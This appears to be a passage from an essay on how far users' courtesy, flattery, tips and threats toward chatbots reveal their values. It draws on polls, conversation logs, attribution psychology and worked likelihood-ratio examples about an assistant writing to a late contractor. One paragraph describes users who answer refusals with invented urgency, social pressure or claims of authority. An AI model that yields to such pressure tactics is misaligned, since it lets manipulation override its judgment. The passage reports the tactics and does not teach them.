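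The differences between groups are smaller than the differences between polls. KnowTechie reports that in YouGov's poll of 17 countries, 21 percent of women and 17 percent of men say they always use polite language with AI, while 29 percent of women and 33 percent of men say they rarely or never do. In Talker Research's 2024 poll, 56 percent of Generation Z called themselves polite, compared with 39 percent of baby boomers.

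Reported politeness varies more by country than by sex. In the YouGov survey, the figure for British users was 45 percent, 13 points higher than for Americans, who speak the same language. Denmark came last, which may be partly because Danish has no everyday equivalent of "please". An assistant that measured courtesy by counting "please" and "thank you" would rate the average user in Dubai above the average user in Copenhagen, but it would be wrong to conclude that Danes care less about how they treat people.

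### Manners without a belief in feelings

People were polite to computers long before computers could hold a conversation. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued this in *The Media Equation* (1996), and researchers call the idea "computers are social actors". According to the summary in *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), people unconsciously apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to computers, even when they know the computers are artificial.

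People can therefore say "please" to a chatbot without believing it has feelings or planning to get more out of it. This supports the large group who told Talker Research that it's just their way. But it also makes their answer less informative, because people who act automatically have to work out their reasons afterwards, like everybody else. Someone who noticed that they say "please" and couldn't think why would probably give the same answer.

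Users also distinguish courtesy from concern for the machine. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans, matched to the population by sex, age and politics, to judge 100 things that people might do with AI or to it. Each participant rated 12 of them from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable", so about 70 people rated each item. Participants rated thanking an AI assistant as the most acceptable treatment of AI, but they also accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing.

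Eriksson and colleagues call this a striking paradox. It is less puzzling if people say thanks mainly out of good manners. Thanking a machine takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, while keeping it running because it asks would mean accepting that its wishes count. The researchers also cite a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which 71 percent of Americans thought sentient AIs would deserve respectful treatment and 85 percent thought AIs should remain subservient to humans.

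The acceptability ratings alone can't establish that courtesy to AI is becoming a social norm, because a norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what people expect of one another. Nearly everybody finds it acceptable to whistle while walking the dog, but nobody expects others to do it. It would be evidence of a norm if people thought others *should* say "thank you" to AI and thought less of those who didn't.

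Some evidence suggests that politeness to AI is a social norm. In Talker Research's 2026 poll, 64 percent of the office workers thought it important to show AI common courtesy. TechRadar notes that in 2018 Amazon introduced Magic Word, a feature that encouraged children to say "please" and "thank you" to its voice assistant. It also quotes an industry analyst who worries that rudeness to AI will spread to dealings with people if it becomes acceptable. But when YouGov asked 3,516 American adults *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025), the most common answer got only 46 percent. If there is a norm, it is new and much of the population doesn't yet hold it.

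The office worker who is polite to AI to avoid becoming rude is the most informative user in these polls for the assistant writing the contractor's message. She says "please" to AI as practice for dealing with others, so it does reflect a view about how to treat people.

### Politeness in recorded conversations

Logs of real conversations show how users write without relying on their descriptions of themselves, which can be flattering. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among the prompts that asked for something, they counted those with a politeness marker, which could be a "please", a greeting, thanks or praise. They found markers in 158 of the 977 such prompts from 2023 (16.2 percent) and 107 of the 984 from 2025 (10.9 percent).

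A drop that large would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size, but it could have occurred without anyone becoming less courteous. ChatGPT gained many users between the two years, and the newcomers may write differently from the enthusiasts of 2023. Users also choose which conversations to share, and may prefer funny or impressive ones.

The form of the prompts also changed. The number consisting of sentence fragments or pasted material without any instruction rose from 80 to 164. Someone who pastes only an error message doesn't write a sentence where "please" would fit. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can work out for itself, and regard the loss of politeness markers largely as a side effect of no longer writing full sentences.

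They also took a preliminary look at prompts associated with the r/ChatGPT forum, where people trade prompting advice, and found the opposite trends. If that holds for politeness too, people who follow prompting tips became more polite while the general public became less so. That would fit with some people who follow these tips using courtesy as a tactic, but it doesn't prove it, because longer and more carefully written prompts also have more room for a "please".

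A far larger count comes from Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model read the conversations and gave each one a single label for the user's tone:

| Label | What it means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
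| Blunt | terse commands or bare requests, nothing to soften them, no response to the AI's work | 81.5% |
| Neutral | matter-of-fact, without the usual politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Deferential | excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

The word "blunt" makes users sound harsher than they are, because it covers plain instructions such as "Fix column C." By this definition, most of what people say to each other while they cook or move furniture is also blunt. The politeness markers in 10.9 percent of ChatGPT prompts look quite normal next to the 7 percent of spoken requests that contained a "please" in Chalfoun and colleagues' recordings, although the ChatGPT figure also counts greetings and thanks. The difference between "blunt" and "neutral" conversations is also small,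 since neither contains politeness markers, so it is safer to combine them and say that about 93 percent of the conversations were neither noticeably polite nor noticeably rude.

The labels deserve some caution. Shao and colleagues tested each of their labelling instructions on ten conversations from a public collection. At first the model's labels matched the human ones only 56 percent of the time, and the researchers reworded the instructions until they matched on all ten. They couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations, which they never saw. A single label also hides variation, since a user who writes "please" once and then sends fifteen bare commands could reasonably count as polite or blunt. Anthropic had also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total, and some of the rudest may have been among them.

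Even so, an error of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion that most people give a chatbot instructions without noticeable courtesy or hostility. Their tone will therefore usually give an assistant very little evidence of what they value.

### Writing to people and writing to machines

People write more politely to other people than to chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025), two researchers at Amazon, compared users' messages to human agents with users' messages to chatbots. A language model rated every message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5 percent higher on politeness and formality, which the researchers treated as one quality, and 5.3 percent higher on grammar. If the messages to chatbots averaged 2 on the politeness scale, those to humans averaged about 2.3.

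Users were less polite to chatbots than to human agents, but they gave chatbots as much information, stated their requests as clearly and expressed as much emotion. Greater anger therefore doesn't explain the difference in politeness. Users seem to have left out the parts of the message that only a person would appreciate. Zhang and Yu suspect that users see chatbots as less socially sensitive. They also cite earlier research on services where humans and software share the work. Users of those services wrote longer and more elaborate messages when they knew a human was involved, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

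Amazon's privacy rules prevented the researchers from releasing the messages or the raw scores, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Users who reach a human agent may also have different problems from those who talk to a chatbot. Mitiaeva and Xiao were concerned about such differences between their two collections, one of ChatGPT conversations and one of people chatting with each other, so they compared politeness only between the two speakers within each conversation. ChatGPT's users softened their language very slightly more than ChatGPT did.

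If the gap Zhang and Yu found is real, a user's tone towards an assistant will tend to understate how polite they are to people. The assistant could correct for this by writing to the contractor a little more politely than its user writes to it, but this would only get the average right. Zhang and Yu don't report whether the users who are politest to chatbots are also the politest to human agents, and a difference between two averages can't show this. The assistant needs to know it before using one person's tone as evidence about that person.

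Tone also changes during a conversation. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 1,684 participants. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, politeness faded faster when people dealt with an AI than with a person, and a human-like avatar slowed the decline. Mehta and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 25 people used more politeness markers when they spoke to ChatGPT than when they typed, and rated it as more conscious when they spoke. The second study is very small, but both results suggest that people become more polite when a machine looks or sounds more like a person.

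*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) seems at first to contradict this. The study covers about 295,000 English conversations from a free website that offered a range of chatbots in 2023. Users rarely said "please" in their first message. The word became much more common in their second, then declined and levelled off. Words of thanks became more common until the fourth message. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that people start out as if they were using a search engine, read a fluent reply, and then begin to write as they would to a person.

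The increase may have more ordinary explanations. The researchers divided the number of polite words by the length of the message, and later messages were shorter. One "please" makes up 1 percent of a 100-word prompt but 5 percent of a 20-word follow-up, so the measure can rise without anyone saying "please" more often. Many users also leave after one answer, and those who stay may be more polite to begin with. A second request often follows an answer that wasn't quite right, and users may then say "please" as they would to a person who seemed unwilling to help.

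The logs match the experiment more closely after the second message, when "please" declines in the logs too. An assistant could reach a different conclusion about a user from their first prompt than from their tenth.

### Why polls and logs disagree

In Future's survey, 67 percent of American users called themselves polite, yet only 5.6 percent of the Claude conversations were labeled polite. Some people surely exaggerate how polite they are. Only 7 percent admitted to sometimes being impolite in Talker Research's 2024 poll, while nearly 70 percent of users in a survey reported by TechRadar admitted to swearing at a chatbot. But polls and logs could differ this much even if everyone told the truth.

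Polls count each user once, but logs count messages or conversations, so heavy users have more weight in logs. Suppose seven out of ten users are polite in every message but send only five messages a week, while the other three are never polite and send a hundred each. A poll would find that 70 percent of the users are polite. A week's log would contain 335 messages, of which 35, or about 10 percent, are polite.

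Poll results also depend on whether the question asks about *ever* being polite or *always* being polite. If every user added a politeness marker to 11 percent of their prompts at random, about 90 percent of users would have used at least one after 20 prompts. Those users could all truthfully say that they use "please" and "thank you" with AI, as 86 percent of Talker Research's office workers did, while markers would still appear in only about 11 percent of logged prompts, as in Šekrst and Karlić's sample.

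The polls and logs also cover different populations. The polls cover people who answer online surveys, and some polls include voice assistants. The logs cover people who share their ChatGPT conversations, or who used Claude during two weeks in spring 2026. Many respondents may also use "polite" to mean that they don't insult the machine, and by that standard almost all of the Claude conversations were polite. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to survey a group of users and then read the same people's chats.

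Better logs still wouldn't reveal users' motives. People in the polls say "please" from habit, from principle, to avoid becoming rude, to get a better answer and to placate future robots, and counting politeness markers can't separate these reasons. Occasionally the timing of a message reveals a motive, though most conversations offer no such clue. In studying how users respond to difficulties in the Claude conversations, Shao and colleagues identified a group who met refusals with urgency, emotional stakes, social pressure or claims of authority. When a user mentions an emergency only after the assistant has refused, the purpose is fairly obvious.

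### Leaving courtesy out for practical reasons

A lack of courtesy is just as ambiguous. In Future's survey, about 60 percent of the Americans who weren't polite to AI said they wanted to keep their requests short, and the other 40 percent didn't see the point. Among British respondents who weren't polite, the split was about two-thirds to one-third. Neither reason implies that the person is curt with people, who take longer than an AI does to read a message and may mind how it sounds.

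Some users may leave out courtesy on principle. The Prindle Post (2025), an ethics magazine, argues that the nature of chatbots gives people no special reason to be polite to them, since they aren't conscious and can't take offence. Extra words also use electricity and water, so a person who wants to limit the harm they do has some reason to omit them. Šekrst and Karlić recount that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said users' politeness costs his company tens of millions of dollars a year, though he called it "money well spent".

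How much energy politeness uses depends on the form it takes. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran 10,000 conversations that ended with a thank-you through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Replying to each thank-you used 0.245 watt-hours on average, enough to run a 5-watt bulb for nearly three minutes. Larger models used more. The model uses this energy to process the whole conversation again and write another reply, and writing a word fragment takes about 35 times as much energy as reading one. Adding "please" to a request the user was going to send anyway therefore uses thousands of times less energy than sending a separate thank-you, provided that it doesn't lengthen the answer.

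Experts disagree about whether polite prompts use enough energy to matter. RNZ's *Do we need to be saying 'please' and 'thanks' to AI?* quotes one who compares the energy used by extra-polite prompts across the US to the output of a nuclear reactor, and another who thinks such claims may be overblown because the energy use comes mainly from generating complex answers. Delavande and colleagues' measurements support the second view for a "please" within a request, but a separate thank-you makes the model generate another answer. A user who has read about this might keep the "please" and drop the thanks, and an assistant that saw only the logs could mistake environmental concern for ingratitude.

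## Why a tone with several possible causes is weak evidence

A user may type "please" because they hold a norm of courtesy, because they always have, or because they think it improves the answer. If only the norm could produce the word, seeing it once would prove that the user holds the norm. Every other possible cause makes the word weaker evidence. For example, if one user in five types "please" only to get a better answer, the word can lose about half its value as evidence. It rarely becomes worthless, though, and there are good objections to suspecting users of tactics.

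### The discounting principle

Suppose someone sets a new lawn sprinkler to run overnight, finds the grass wet in the morning, and concludes that the sprinkler works. Then they read that it rained. The sprinkler may still have run, but the wet grass is now weak evidence that it did. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, use this example to introduce causal discounting, in which people lose confidence in one cause when they learn of another that could have produced the same effect.

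The psychologist Harold Kelley developed discounting into a general principle of how people explain behaviour, and he summarised his work on such explanations in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). The principle is that an observer shouldn't credit an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is also present, as Gilbert and Malone put it in *The Correspondence Bias* (1995). A balloon that rises on a windy day may or may not contain helium, and a senator who defends abortion rights before an audience that supports them may be sincere or pandering.

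*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) restates a 1965 argument by Edward Jones and Keith Davis that observers learn most about a person from an act that the person chose freely and that few others would have performed. If everybody favours a ban on alcohol, an observer learns nothing new about a man by watching him vote for one. A textbook chapter, *Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution*, gives the example of Tess, who shakes your hand when you are introduced and says that it's nice to meet you. She may be friendly, but people are expected to do this when introduced. If she had stuck out her tongue and walked off, you could much more easily conclude that she is unfriendly.

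To judge how strongly a "please" suggests that a user holds the norm, the assistant needs to know how much rarer the word is among users without the norm than among users with it. On this account, "please" might look like good evidence because nobody demands it and most prompts to a chatbot don't contain it. But an act can be rare because few people have any reason to perform it, and still have several possible reasons behind it when it occurs.

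Immanuel Kant described a similar problem in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Duty forbids a shopkeeper to overcharge an inexperienced customer, but honesty is also good for business. *Do Your Duty*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, explains that an honest act done from self-interest accords with duty without expressing what Kant calls a good will. The philosopher David Velleman contrasts two such shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract more customers, while the other would rather cheat them and refrains only because it is wrong.

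Kant used the example of an honest shopkeeper to discuss which acts have moral worth, but it also applies to predicting what people want. Suppose one shopkeeper gives correct change out of duty and another does it to protect his business, and each hires someone to mind the till. With regular customers, the employee doesn't need to know the owner's motive, because both owners want the correct change given. With a tourist who can't count the local coins and will never come back, the two owners might want different things, and the employee can't tell what his owner wants from years of correct receipts. Kant thought motives were even harder to tell apart when someone has a direct inclination to do what duty requires. Many users are probably in that position, since they can enjoy being polite, think it right and also suspect that it helps.

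### How well people and models discount

People discount too little, at least in the best-known experiments. Jones and Harris gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's exam answer. They told some readers that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the instructor had assigned one. Each reader then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

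Readers rated writers' support for Castro at 59.6 on average when the writers had chosen to defend him and 44.1 when the instructor had told them to, so they made some allowance for the assignment. But they rated writers assigned to argue against Castro some 20 points lower than those assigned to defend him. The assignment should have made both essays nearly worthless as evidence of what their writers thought, yet readers still took each writer to believe much of what the essay argued. They disagreed most about the writer told to defend Castro, with some giving the essay a lot of weight and others almost ignoring it.

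Jones and Harris had expected the assignment to matter more. They ran a second experiment, in which some readers first had to write an assigned essay, and a third with speeches about racial segregation. The tendency appeared in all three. Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, conceded that critics could attribute some of the early results to flaws in the experiments, but judged that the tendency had survived. Gilbert and Malone call it the correspondence bias, and describe it as inferring someone's character from behaviour that the situation fully explains.

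But the readers may have been partly right. The instructor assigned a side but not the arguments, so a writer could still reveal something about their opinion by how well they argued. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses probability theory to work out when an assigned essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion. The instructor must assign sides regardless of what the writers think, and the assignment must compel writers of every opinion equally. If opponents of Castro are more likely to refuse or to write a weak defence of him, a strong defence is still some evidence of support.

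Jennings also asked 127 students to judge such a writer and to report their own assumptions. Their average judgments fitted the theory closely if they saw the assignment as strong but not irresistible pressure. People who overestimate what an assigned essay reveals may therefore be reasoning consistently from a mistaken view of the pressure on the writer, although Jennings still thinks their conclusions are probably wrong. An assistant could likewise calculate correctly and still read too much into every "please" because it underestimates how many users type the word for effect.

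Language models may be better than people at discounting one possible cause when they learn that another is present. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) gave more than 20 models short scenarios in which either of two independent causes could produce an effect, and compared their answers with those of 48 students who had earlier done the same tasks. When the effect had occurred, the students rated one cause about 10 points more likely on a 100-point scale if the other was absent than if it was present. The difference was much larger for most models. Some older models did worse. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus discounted more than people did, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro became more confident of one cause when they learned of the other.

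The scenarios in these tests name both causes, so they leave out the hardest part of the assistant's problem, which is thinking of a cause that nobody has mentioned. A user who writes "please" doesn't add that they found it in a list of tricks. In the 2026 tests, most models relied on the stated causes more than people did and allowed less for unstated ones. Real conversations also contain plenty of text that is irrelevant to why the user said "please", and many models discounted less when the researchers put irrelevant text in the prompt, though reasoning step by step largely corrected this.

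Psychologists still disagree about whether people generally discount too little, too much or about the right amount, partly because it is hard to know what the right amount is. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a 1995 answer from Morris and Larrick, in which the right amount depends on how likely each cause was beforehand, how reliably each one produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. A short calculation about "please" can include all of these factors.

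### What one "please" is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of an assistant's users believe in being courteous and write "please" in 50 percent of their messages, while the other half write it in 10 percent. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the ratio for "please" is 50 divided by 10, or 5.

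Before the assistant reads the message, the odds that the user holds the norm are even. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent. Counting messages gives the same result. Out of 200 messages, 100 from each group, 60 contain "please", and norm-holders wrote 50 of those.

Now suppose that 20 percent of the users in each group always write "please" because they think it improves the answer. Of the 100 messages from norm-holders, 20 contain it for this reason, as do half of the remaining 80, which makes 60. Of the 100 messages from the others, 20 contain it as a tactic and 8 for some other reason, which makes 28. The ratio drops from 5 to 2.1, and the probability that the user holds the norm drops from 83 to 68 percent. If *s* is the share of tacticians in both groups, the likelihood ratio is

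(*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)) / (*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*))

and it changes with *s* as follows:

| Share who always write "please" for effect | Norm-holders' messages with "please" | Others' messages with "please" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the norm after a "please" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 1.4 | 58% |

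The ratio falls quickly because the tactic has a much larger effect on how often people write "please" if they would otherwise seldom write it. When 20 percent of users are tacticians, norm-holders write "please" only a fifth more often than before, while the others write it nearly three times as often. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe the same mechanism in the work of Ajzen and Fishbein, who applied likelihood ratios to the explanation of behaviour in 1975. A plausible alternative cause makes the act more probable among people who lack the original cause, which increases the ratio's denominator.

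An assistant can reach the same figures by averaging. Among the 88 messages with "please" in the 20 percent case, 40 come from tacticians and 48 from everybody else. Half of the tacticians hold the norm, so a tactical "please" leaves the probability that the sender holds it at 50 percent. An ordinary "please" raises it to 83 percent. The assistant doesn't know which kind it has, so it uses the average over all 88, which is 68 percent. With groups of equal size, the result therefore depends on the share of "please"s that are tactical, which can be much larger than the share of users who are tacticians.

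This matters when "please" is rare, as it is in practice. Suppose norm-holders write "please" in 10 percent of their messages and others in 2 percent. The ratio without tacticians is still 5, but if only 5 percent of users write the word for effect, the ratio falls to 2.1. Tacticians would then account for nearly half of the messages containing "please". The word would appear in about 11 percent of messages overall, roughly as often as politeness markers in Šekrst and Karlić's 2025 sample.

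If a user admits to writing "please" only because it works, the ratio is 1 and the assistant should return to its original estimate of 50 percent. It shouldn't go lower, because in this example many users who hold the norm also use politeness as a tactic, just as it can rain on a night when the sprinkler runs.

These figures apply to a single message. More messages from the same person add less evidence than one might expect, because someone who writes "please" as a tactic does so every time. Threats would need different figures, because few people make them out of habit.

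### Missing courtesy and unequal groups

Tacticians make a "please" weaker evidence of the norm, but they don't weaken the evidence from a missing "please". In the first example, without tacticians, 140 of the 200 messages lack the word, and norm-holders wrote 50 of those, or 36 percent. With 20 percent tacticians, 112 messages lack it, and norm-holders wrote 40, again 36 percent. The share stays the same because tacticians never leave the word out. If half of all users were tacticians, a "please" would raise the probability that a user holds the norm by only 8 points, while its absence would lower it by 14.

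But some people also leave courtesy out on purpose, for instance to keep their prompts short. If another 20 percent of both groups never write "please" for such reasons, its absence leaves the probability at 40 percent instead of 36. With the more realistic rates of 10 and 2 percent, hardly anyone writes the word, so its absence lowers the probability only from 50 to 48 percent, even without such users.

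Everything so far assumes that tacticians are equally common in both groups, which may well be false. This assumption corresponds to Jennings's condition that the assignment be equally compelling for everybody. Suppose that 10 percent of norm-holders write "please" for effect but 60 percent of the others do. Norm-holders then write it in 55 percent of their messages and the others in 64 percent. The ratio is 0.86, so a "please" is slight evidence against the norm and lowers the probability that the sender holds it to 46 percent. Khemlani and Oppenheimer use "explaining away" only when belief in the original cause returns to its starting point, and "discounting" in the strict sense when it falls below that point, as it does here.

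This reversal requires a large gap. If 10 percent of norm-holders are tacticians, more than half of the other users would have to be tacticians too. Norm-holders could also be the more likely tacticians, since people who value courtesy may more readily believe that it works, and people who dislike being nice to software may ignore the advice. If 20 percent of norm-holders used the tactic and nobody else did, the ratio would be 6, and a "please" would be better evidence of the norm than if the tactic didn't exist. The polls on politeness to AI don't compare tacticians with and without a courtesy norm. An assistant therefore doesn't know how strongly to discount a "please", and can't entirely rule out that it should give it more weight instead.

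### Politeness between people is often a tactic too

One could object that a "please" to a chatbot is no worse as evidence than a "please" to a neighbour. People are often polite to each other for gain, as when they ask nicely to borrow a ladder, yet small children still learn a norm of courtesy by watching them. If a possible ulterior motive made courtesy such weak evidence, it is hard to see how children could do this. The case for discounting politeness to chatbots would then also rule out a kind of learning that does happen.

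Part of the answer is that children have an easier task, which is to learn what the people around them do and expect. They can mostly ignore private motives. If nearly everyone says "please" and frowns at those who don't, a child can pick up the rule without knowing who means it. An assistant could learn how people commonly write to chatbots in the same way. But to draft the contractor's letter, it has to know what this particular user wants, and a single polite request is weak evidence of that, just as it is between people.

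More importantly, the objection is right that a self-interested motive doesn't always compete with a norm. A client might be polite to contractors only because they expect it and do worse work for rude clients. He is acting in his own interest, but he is also complying with a rule because other people expect him to. That counts as following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, which allows for rewards and punishments. It would therefore be a mistake to treat his self-interest as an alternative to the norm and discount his politeness for that reason.

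His motive also makes little difference to an assistant that writes to contractors for him. He'll usually want a polite letter whether he is polite out of respect or to get his roof finished, because the contractor expects the same thing either way.

People can be polite purely as a tactic, without following a norm of courtesy, much more easily with a chatbot than with another person. A user who adds "please" because a prompting guide recommends it only has to believe that the word makes a good answer more likely. She needn't believe that the chatbot expects courtesy or would mind its absence. She may choose the word as she would choose keywords for a search, and nobody would judge her manners by those.

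Some users are polite to a chatbot because they follow a norm, either automatically or because other people expect it. An assistant shouldn't discount their politeness as a tactic. But the norm may apply only to machines, or concern only what other people would think if they saw the chat. In either case, their politeness wouldn't show how they want to treat a contractor who is two weeks late.

The difficult case is a user who thinks courtesy works on chatbots because it works on people. Chatbots learn from human writing, so she reasons that they will respond to polite requests as people do. Her "please" is plainly a tactic, but it rests on a belief about people, which also applies to the contractor. She would probably want a polite letter, if only because she expects it to succeed. If the assistant went back to 50 percent for a user like her, it would ignore useful evidence. How far the assistant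 should discount a "please" depends on why the user thinks it works, and the assistant can't tell that from the word alone.

### If most courtesy is habit

Tacticians may be too rare to matter, since most polite users cite habit or principle. The polls don't rule out a tactical share of either 3 or 30 percent of all "please"s. In the first example, if 3 percent are tactical, a "please" raises the probability of the norm to 82 percent, compared with 83 percent if none are, so an assistant could ignore tactics with little error. If 30 percent are tactical, it raises the probability only to 73 percent.

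Habit, however, can also produce a "please" without the norm. Somebody who has typed the word since childhood may not care whether others use it, or whether an assistant uses it on their behalf. The first example allowed for such people by assuming that users without the norm write "please" in 10 percent of their messages. If habit is really the main cause of courtesy, as the objection holds, then tactics are a less likely explanation for a "please", but the 10 percent figure may be too low. At 30 percent, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7 and the probability of the norm after a "please" falls to 63 percent, even if nobody uses the word as a tactic.

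Whether habit counts as a rival explanation depends on what the assistant is trying to find out. Habitual courtesy comes from dealings with people, so it is fairly good evidence of how the user ordinarily writes to them, and a letter with a "please" in it would sound like the user. It is poorer evidence of what the user thinks people owe one another. It is also poorer evidence of what the user would want now that the contractor has missed a deadline, because habit reflects what people do in normal situations.

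Most clients probably want a civil letter however they word their prompts, so the assistant has reason to be polite even without a "please". The first example used even odds to keep the calculation simple. If 90 percent of clients want a civil letter and the other numbers stay the same, a "please" raises the probability to 98 percent without tacticians and to 95 percent if a fifth of users are tacticians. A missing "please" lowers it to 83 percent. The assistant should write a civil letter in every case, so it doesn't need to decide what the "please" meant. It has more reason to look for evidence on questions where clients differ, such as whether to offer a bonus or mention the unpaid invoice, and a "please" has little bearing on those.

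### What a tactical "please" can still reveal

A user who chooses their tone for effect believes that wording matters beyond the instructions themselves, and perhaps that the assistant holds back effort unless coaxed. They also care enough about the result to try. The assistant could reasonably respond by checking its work carefully, or by mentioning that a clear description of the task would help more. Such conclusions about the current task and the user's view of the assistant are much safer than conclusions about how the user treats people.

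How someone carries out a tactic may also reveal their values. Jennings assumes that writers under pressure end up somewhere between their own view and the one they were told to express. In one worked example, attitudes run from −4 to 4, and a writer under strong pressure is told to argue for a position of 2. If the essay scores 3, a reader should estimate the writer's own attitude at about 2.2. If it scores 1, the estimate should be −0.7, which puts the writer on the opposite side even though the essay is mildly in favour. A writer who does less than the instructor asked is probably reluctant, and one who does more probably agrees.

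By the same reasoning, a user who has read advice to be warm and encouraging but writes only "pls" may dislike being warm to an assistant, while one who goes well beyond the advice may be sincere. To tell them apart, the assistant would have to know what advice they had read. The students in Jennings's study knew what the instructor had asked for, but an assistant usually sees only the "pls", which could just as well come from a courteous person in a hurry.

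## Flattery, tips, threats and invented hardship, one by one

A tip or a threat usually reveals very little about a user, even though hardly anyone offers money or threatens violence out of habit, the way many people type "please". So few people mean these offers and threats seriously that a small number of users trying out a trick can easily outnumber them.

### Flattery

Edward Jones, who ran the Castro essay experiments with Harris, also wrote *Ingratiation* (1964), a book on flattery and similar behaviour. He defined ingratiation as strategic behaviour "illicitly designed" to make someone find you attractive as a person (quoted on EPFL's *Ingratiation* page). Whether an act is ingratiation depends on its motive. In an example from Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation rather than plain helpfulness if you hope to borrow the friend's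 car.

People usually ingratiate themselves with someone who has more power and can give them something. According to Vonk, bystanders spot this easily because they notice that the flatterer depends on the person being praised. That person is less suspicious because they enjoy the praise.

An assistant should judge the praise it receives as a bystander would. A user who writes "you're the best at this" needs a spreadsheet fixed, and so has a reason to flatter. But nearly everyone who opens a chat needs something, so this doesn't separate tactical flatterers from sincere ones. Timing helps a little more, because praise before the work starts may be an attempt to improve it, while praise at the end of a conversation gains the user nothing.

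Some praise is harder to interpret. One prompt that Šekrst and Karlić quote opens with "Great work thank you, great length!" and then reminds the chatbot not to move on to future topics. The user may have been pleased, or may have been softening a correction, as people do at work. Either way, the prompt shows that the length was right, which is more useful to the assistant than any guess about the user's character.

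Some apparent flattery is an instruction. Users write sentences like "You are a world-class accountant" to give the model a role. Other flattery is neither a tactic nor quite sincere. Vonk notes that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it, and that they also do it to keep a conversation pleasant.

Jones's account gives no reason to think that a flatterer wants flattery back. An employee who praises the boss to get a raise wouldn't be satisfied with a compliment. Similarly, a user who praises the assistant to get correct formulas doesn't want to be told that the spreadsheet is brilliant, and may overlook a mistake in it as a result. Users whose praise is sincere may enjoy some warmth in return, but they also need to hear about the mistake.

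A compliment might still reveal that the user believes encouragement gets good work out of people. If so, they might want some in the letter to the contractor, but it would have to be about the contractor's work. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, advises that effective flattery is neither vague nor excessive and focuses on something the other person is unsure about. "You're the best at this" would fit any recipient, so it reveals little about how the user would praise a particular person.

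### Whether anyone means the tip or the threat

A promise or a threat expresses an intention, which Searle calls its sincerity condition in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Someone who promises insincerely expresses the intention without having it. A teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University lists further rules from Searle, including that promisers must believe they can do the act and that it is good for the hearer. The second of these rules is why "I promise I will hit you" sounds like a threat.

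"I'll tip you $200" breaks most of these rules when said to a chatbot. The user can't pay and almost certainly doesn't intend to, and it is unclear how the money would benefit a program. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which is about AI agents that promise things they can't deliver, cites Searle for the point that a promise is defective if the speaker can't carry it out. The same point applies to a user who offers a chatbot a tip.

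The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes ways in which such an utterance can fail. If I promise to meet you for lunch and don't intend to come, I have made a promise and abused it. If I mumble "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in my sleep, I have promised nothing. The offer of $200 could fail in either way, depending on what the user has in mind:

- It is close to a lie if the user thinks the model will believe in the money and work harder for it.
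- It is a pretence if the user is playing along with a joke and expects nobody to take it seriously, as with a tip of a trillion dollars.
- It is a copied formula if the user pasted it from a list of tricks and means no more by it than by a search keyword.

Only the lie would be evidence about the user's honesty, and it would be weak evidence, because many people who would never cheat a contractor may see nothing wrong with deceiving a machine.

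Both obvious conclusions from the tip would be harmful in the contractor's letter. If the assistant decides that the user is generous, it may offer a bonus the user never wanted to pay. If it decides that the user approves of empty promises, it may offer one the user doesn't intend to pay. Either way, the contractor will take the offer as real and expect the money. The tip may show that the user thinks people work better for money, but the user hasn't authorised the assistant to spend any, so the assistant should ask before mentioning a bonus.

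Threats vary more, because users can carry some of them out. A user can cancel a subscription but can't punch a language model or report it to HR. "Fix this or I'm cancelling" is a credible warning to a business, and a client might similarly tell a late contractor that they will hire somebody else. It is therefore better evidence than "I'll punch you" of how the user deals with people who work for them. Still, it is an ordinary thing for a dissatisfied customer to write, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that the user likes to intimidate people.

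### How a few tactical threats ruin the evidence

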